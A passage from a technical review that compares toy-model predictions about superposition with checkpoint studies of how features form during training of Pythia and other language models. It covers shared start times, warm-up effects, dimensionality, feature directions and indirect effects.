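The evidence therefore fits S-shaped growth of single features, but it doesn't test the toy model's collective jumps. A test would have to check whether existing features change their angles to one another when a new one appears, and whether the loss falls at the same time.

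### One starting time for most features

The growth law predicts that rare features start to rise much later than common ones, but in Pythia most emergent features start at about the same time. Ge and colleagues found this shared start near step 1,000 in both model sizes and in two further runs of Pythia-160M with different random seeds. They also found a shared start when they trained the crosscoder on a different text collection, and in a GPT-2 model from Stanford.

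Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can date this turn. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at steps 1,000 and 2,000. "Near step 1,000" could therefore mean any time between steps 512 and 2,000, and features that appear to start together could have started at steps that differ by up to a factor of four. The extra Pythia seeds don't help because they have the same gaps. The Stanford GPT-2 runs have a checkpoint every 50 steps in this range, so a crosscoder trained on those could date the turn about ten times more precisely.

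Learning-rate warm-up is another possible cause. Training usually starts with a tiny learning rate and raises it to its peak early in the run. A warm-up of 1% of training, a common length, would end at step 1,430 in a run of 143,000 steps, which is inside the interval in which the features start.

Warm-up could also bring starting times closer together while it lasts. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero, its running total grows with the square of the number of steps. Under the growth law, a feature ten times rarer than another would then take about 3.2 times as many steps to form, instead of ten times.

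The GPT-2 result is a weak check on whether the end of warm-up triggers the turn. The Stanford runs last 400,000 steps, so a 1% warm-up would end at step 4,000. If both model families used a 1% warm-up, features would start near step 1,000 in both even though their warm-ups ended at very different times. This would count against the end of warm-up as the trigger, but a direct test would be to train the same model with several warm-up lengths.

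The way Ge and colleagues rescale activations could also make features seem to start together. Xu and colleagues found that early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed in the same direction. If a large shared component like this shrank around step 1,000, rescaling each checkpoint's activations to the same average length would make the norms of all the other features rise at once. But Xu and colleagues saw a severe case in only one of the models they tested. Ge and colleagues' probe check also counts against this explanation, because a linear probe can undo a change of scale, yet its error still tracked the decoder norms.

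The common start is evidence against the simplest version of the growth law, in which each feature develops on its own timescale, independent of the others. It looks more like the parallel learning that occurs when features share a table of weights. The optimizer could also contribute, since language models usually train with variants of Adam, which reduce the advantage of weights that receive large gradients.

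### A simple solution first

In the six-feature toy run, the network learned a linear solution before it separated the individual features. Ge and colleagues looked for a similar early stage in Pythia by comparing the model's predictions with two simple statistics, the overall frequency of each token and its frequency given the previous token. They estimated both from 10 million tokens of text and measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

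Both mismatches fell quickly to low values early in training, before most features had formed. At that stage, the training loss was close to the lowest a model could reach using only these statistics. Ge and colleagues conclude that training has a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase.

The grammar tests in *Crosscoding Through Time* fit this order. They test subject–verb agreement by checking whether the model gives the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens (about step 64) to above 90% at 4 billion tokens (about step 2,000). It learned some of the easier cases by 1 billion tokens (about step 500), including irregular plurals such as "The octopi have", where the word before the verb determines the verb's form.

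Harder cases of subject-verb agreement came later, at around 4 billion tokens. In "The granddaughters of every customer don't", the singular noun "customer" comes just before the verb, so word-pair statistics favour the wrong form, "doesn't". To get the verb right, the model has to use the earlier noun, "granddaughters".

Pythia's training loosely resembles the toy model's. Both networks first learn a coarse solution that accounts for much of the reduction in loss, but the toy network's solution compresses correlated features into a few directions, while Pythia's is a table of which words tend to follow which. Nobody has shown that the language model must finish the first stage before it can start the second. It could learn word pairs first simply because they provide a stronger and more frequent training signal.

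Ge and colleagues also describe the change as a transition from statistics to superposition, which could wrongly suggest that superposition is absent beforehand. A model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions can't give every token a direction at right angles to all the others, so it already has to make token directions overlap to learn word-pair statistics. The change around step 1,000 is probably the start of superposition among more abstract features in the middle layers.

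### Sharing limited space

In a full toy network, a new feature can gain space only if others lose some. Ge and colleagues looked for this in Pythia by tracking the total dimensionality of the crosscoder's latents. The total fell and then rose around the turning point. In the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, it ended at about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell and then rose, but reached a smaller share of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues think initialization features are compressed to make room for emergent ones.

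The size of the dictionary affects these percentages. If K latents have equal lengths and random directions in m dimensions, their total dimensionality is roughly this share of the maximum:

K / (K + m − 1)

The crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 latents, or 128 per dimension, while the one for Pythia-6.9B has 32,768 in 4,096 dimensions, or 8 per dimension. This difference matters more if many latents have almost no length at a given checkpoint.

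| Latents with appreciable length | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 89% |
| One in ten | 93% | 44% |

Ge and colleagues attribute the smaller share in Pythia-6.9B to its smaller dictionary, and these figures suggest this is plausible. The figures also mean that 70% doesn't measure how full the network is. For latents of equal length in Pythia-160M, a total of 70% would mean that the average squared overlap between two latents is about 1.4 times that of random directions. The latents are therefore somewhat more bunched together than random ones.

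The total can also fall and then rise in a toy model. In the six-feature run, six random columns of equal length in three dimensions would have a total of about 2.3. As the network learned the coarse solution, the total would drop to 2 if the three columns of each correlated set pointed the same way and the two sets were at right angles. It would then rise to 3 as the network separated the features into the final octahedron. These values come from idealized arrangements, but they show that a dip needn't mean that old features are making room for new ones.

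It is also unclear why the initialization features fade, because rescaled norms can fall when new features add length, even if the old features haven't weakened, as in the square-to-pentagon example. The measurements are compatible with competition for space but don't demonstrate it. A better test would check whether the features closest to a new one lose dimensionality when it appears, while distant ones don't.

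### Stable directions

When a toy network rearranges, its existing features usually change direction only partly. When a square becomes a pentagon, for example, each old feature keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 to its earlier direction. Ge and colleagues found a much larger change in Pythia, where the directions of emergent features before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. The features then rotated more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after the turn.

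This could happen without the network rotating thousands of existing features by 90°. Emergent features are, by definition, mostly absent before they emerge, but the crosscoder still assigns each a short decoder vector at the early checkpoints. If that early vector is only a residue of the activation threshold, we would expect it to be nearly at right angles to the later one, because two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

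The slow rotation afterwards is more informative because the features clearly exist by then. Xu and colleagues also found that directions keep drifting after a feature's meaning has settled, and become fully stable only late in training. To check that this wasn't caused by passing each autoencoder's weights forward in time, they repeated the process backwards from the final checkpoint and found a similar overall pattern. But both versions make neighbouring autoencoders resemble each other, so both could understate how far the directions move.

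As in the toy model, rotating all the features together would leave the angles between them unchanged, and neither study distinguishes such a rotation from a change in the features' positions relative to each other. Researchers could distinguish them by finding the single rotation that best aligns the features at two checkpoints and measuring how much movement remains.

Most features last once they have formed. Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features are present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of their 32 checkpoints, or 66%, are from step 1,000 or later, so an emergent feature with a lifetime above 60% must survive for nearly all of the time available to it. The toy model's prediction that features persist therefore holds up well, but its small, orderly rotations remain untested.

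### The order in which features form

In a simple toy model, frequency and importance determine the order in which features form. Ge and colleagues tested complexity instead. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the texts that most strongly activated each of 100 randomly chosen emergent features and asked it to rate each feature's complexity from 1, for a single word or token, to 5, for varied contexts with a common theme. More complex features tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.309.

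The correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak times. With 100 features, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.12 to 0.48, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain. The correlation is also with when features peak, which can be long after they start to form.

This doesn't test the toy prediction, which is about how rare a feature is, not how complex. A feature for one unusual word, for example, is simple but rare. The crosscoder records how often each latent is active, so researchers could test the prediction by comparing activation frequency with starting time. They should compare features of similar complexity, since rarity and complexity may be related.

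Guo and colleagues studied features of unequal frequency in toy networks, but they varied width rather than training time. As the networks widened, features gained representation roughly in order from most frequent to rarest. Frequent features also received more of the hidden space, yet their columns were slightly shorter because they needed less correction for interference. In the strong-superposition networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, frequent features instead tended to have longer columns. Decoder norm is therefore an unreliable proxy for frequency when testing this order.

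Other evidence points to an order that the toy model doesn't contain. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared early, around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features appeared later. This makes sense because induction heads rely on information from previous-token heads, so an induction feature can't form until the previous-token features have, however often it would be useful.

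Xu and colleagues similarly found that features for specific tokens are present from the start, while features for broader concepts form gradually. One feature initially responded to the word "firm" in every sense, but by the end of training it responded mainly when the word meant a company.

*Crosscoding Through Time* reports a related change in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Its early checkpoints often had separate grammatical features for different languages, and some of these later merged into shared ones. For several languages, overlap with other languages dipped in the middle of training before rising. It stayed low for Hindi and Arabic.

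The correlated toy features developed in the opposite order, starting as groups and then splitting into individual features. This is likely because the language model receives individual tokens as input. Even an untrained network passes on information about which token it received, but it has to learn which tokens belong together.

### When features begin to matter

In the toy model, an isolated feature starts to reduce the loss as soon as its column grows, so being present and being useful go together. *Crosscoding Through Time* tested usefulness separately in language models. For each feature, it estimates how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if the feature's activation were set to zero. This is the feature's indirect effect, IE. Its relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

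RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

A value near 1 means that nearly all of the feature's effect occurs at that checkpoint. The table gives three examples from Pythia-1B.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens (about step 500) | 4 billion tokens (about step 2,000) | 286 billion tokens (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
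| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the most important features often responded to particular word fragments. Later, they were more likely to respond to grammatical categories. Many features were important at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others were important at only one of those points, even though accuracy had hardly changed. The features a model uses can therefore change while its accuracy stays flat, much as features in the toy model can grow while its loss stays flat.

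Ge and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-160M on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns contributed first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" came later, and three of them were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance on this and other tasks. But on a harder task, working out which of two people receives an object, keeping only the top features did not restore performance.

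Decoder norm is an imperfect guide to how a feature's effect changes between checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* removed important features one at a time and compared how much this changed the model's preference at two checkpoints. In one test on Pythia-1B, covering about steps 64 to 500, the ratio of the effects had a correlation of only 0.316 with relative decoder norm, against 0.934 with RelIE. RelIE also did better in most of the other comparisons, but it has a built-in advantage because it approximates the effect of removing a feature. The low correlation for decoder norm is therefore the more useful result, though each correlation was calculated from few features.

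In language models, unlike in the simple toy case, a feature's presence and its usefulness don't always coincide. A diff based on decoder norms can show when a feature becomes readable from the activations, but the rest of the network may start using it at a different time.

### Polygons, pairs and crowded directions

The toy models' most distinctive prediction is that features form antipodal pairs and regular polygons. None of the four checkpoint studies reports looking for these shapes, so they provide no direct evidence for or against them. The circles of months that researchers have found in language models aren't good evidence either, because correlations between the months can produce them.

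Antipodal pairs would be fairly easy to look for. In 768 dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine similarity below −0.2, so a pair near −1 would stand out. Researchers could search a crosscoder's decoder vectors for such pairs at every checkpoint and test whether the two features rarely occur together.

Failing to find polygons in language models would not refute the toy model as a whole because, as Guo and colleagues explain, these shapes occur in networks with few dimensions and few active features. Theoretical work on large toy networks treats the columns as many nearly orthogonal directions whose interference behaves like random noise. Language models are more likely to resemble these large networks.

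*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tests the second case most directly. It distinguishes weak superposition, in which the network represents only the most frequent features and keeps them nearly free of interference, from strong superposition, in which it represents all features, with overlap. The researchers controlled which one a toy network reached by either shrinking its columns during training or pushing them towards length 1.

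They then examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the table of weights that turns final activations into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss, minus a part that doesn't depend on size, fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of −1 for strong superposition.

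The overlap result shows that token directions are crowded, but not that training has arranged them well. With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared overlap is 0.00128, and random directions give 0.00130. An untrained output head would therefore fit the 1/m rule almost as well as a perfectly arranged one.

The agreement in the loss is better evidence, although wider models also tend to be deeper. The paper acknowledges that part of the loss comes from processing in the transformer layers and suggests that this part may shrink at a similar rate. It concludes that language models are in the strong-superposition regime. This is convincing for tokens in the output head, but the number of more abstract features is unknown, so we can't tell whether a model represents all of them.

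Whether a language model is wider than the critical width from Guo and colleagues can depend on how many features it has. In one crosscoder for Pythia-1B, about 215 latents were active per token. If the crosscoder's 16,384 latents are the features, the formula Ē log(n/Ē) gives a critical width of about 930 dimensions, well below the model's 2,048. With a million features, it gives about 1,800. The formula leaves out a constant factor of order one, so in the second case the critical width could be above or below 2,048. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka in which small models trained to imitate a language model stopped improving below a critical width, apparently because they discarded features.

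*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* compares trained models of different widths and leaves training time to future work. It predicts that progress under strong superposition will depend on how the angles between features change, which it couldn't derive from the final geometry. So the evidence that language models end up with crowded directions doesn't show whether those directions settle gradually or in jumps.

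### Where the toy model's assumptions fail

The toy model receives its features as inputs, whereas a language model receives only tokens and must compute all other features in layers that are still being trained. A feature may be missing from a middle layer because the network hasn't yet learned to store it, or because earlier layers can't yet compute it. Both would look like a plateau in the feature's decoder norm, but only the first corresponds to the toy model's slow growth from a short column. The second probably explains part of the delay between previous-token and induction features.

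Most toy results also assume that features occur independently. In language, the same topic, grammar or document can activate many features together. These correlations can make interference useful as information, and can lead a crosscoder to merge features that the network keeps separate. They also weaken the link between how often a feature occurs and when it starts to form, because related features can strengthen or suppress one another as they grow.

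The training objectives also differ. The toy network is trained to reconstruct every feature, each with a fixed importance, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't favor keeping features that don't help with prediction. The alternating agreement features in Pythia-160M suggest that a feature's usefulness can also change during training, as later layers learn to read it or a better feature replaces it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* argues that the two kinds of loss still depend on width in a similar way when overlaps are small. This similarity doesn't extend to training time, where the softmax can slow learning in a way that the toy model's squared error does not.

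Finally, the toy model has one hidden layer, and the same weights write features into it and read them out. In a language model, many layers write to and read from a shared set of activations, with different weights for each. When Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on all twelve layers of Pythia-160M, most middle layers had the familiar turn near step 1,000. In the first two layers, most features already existed in the untrained network. When a feature appears to start forming can therefore depend on which layer a researcher compares.
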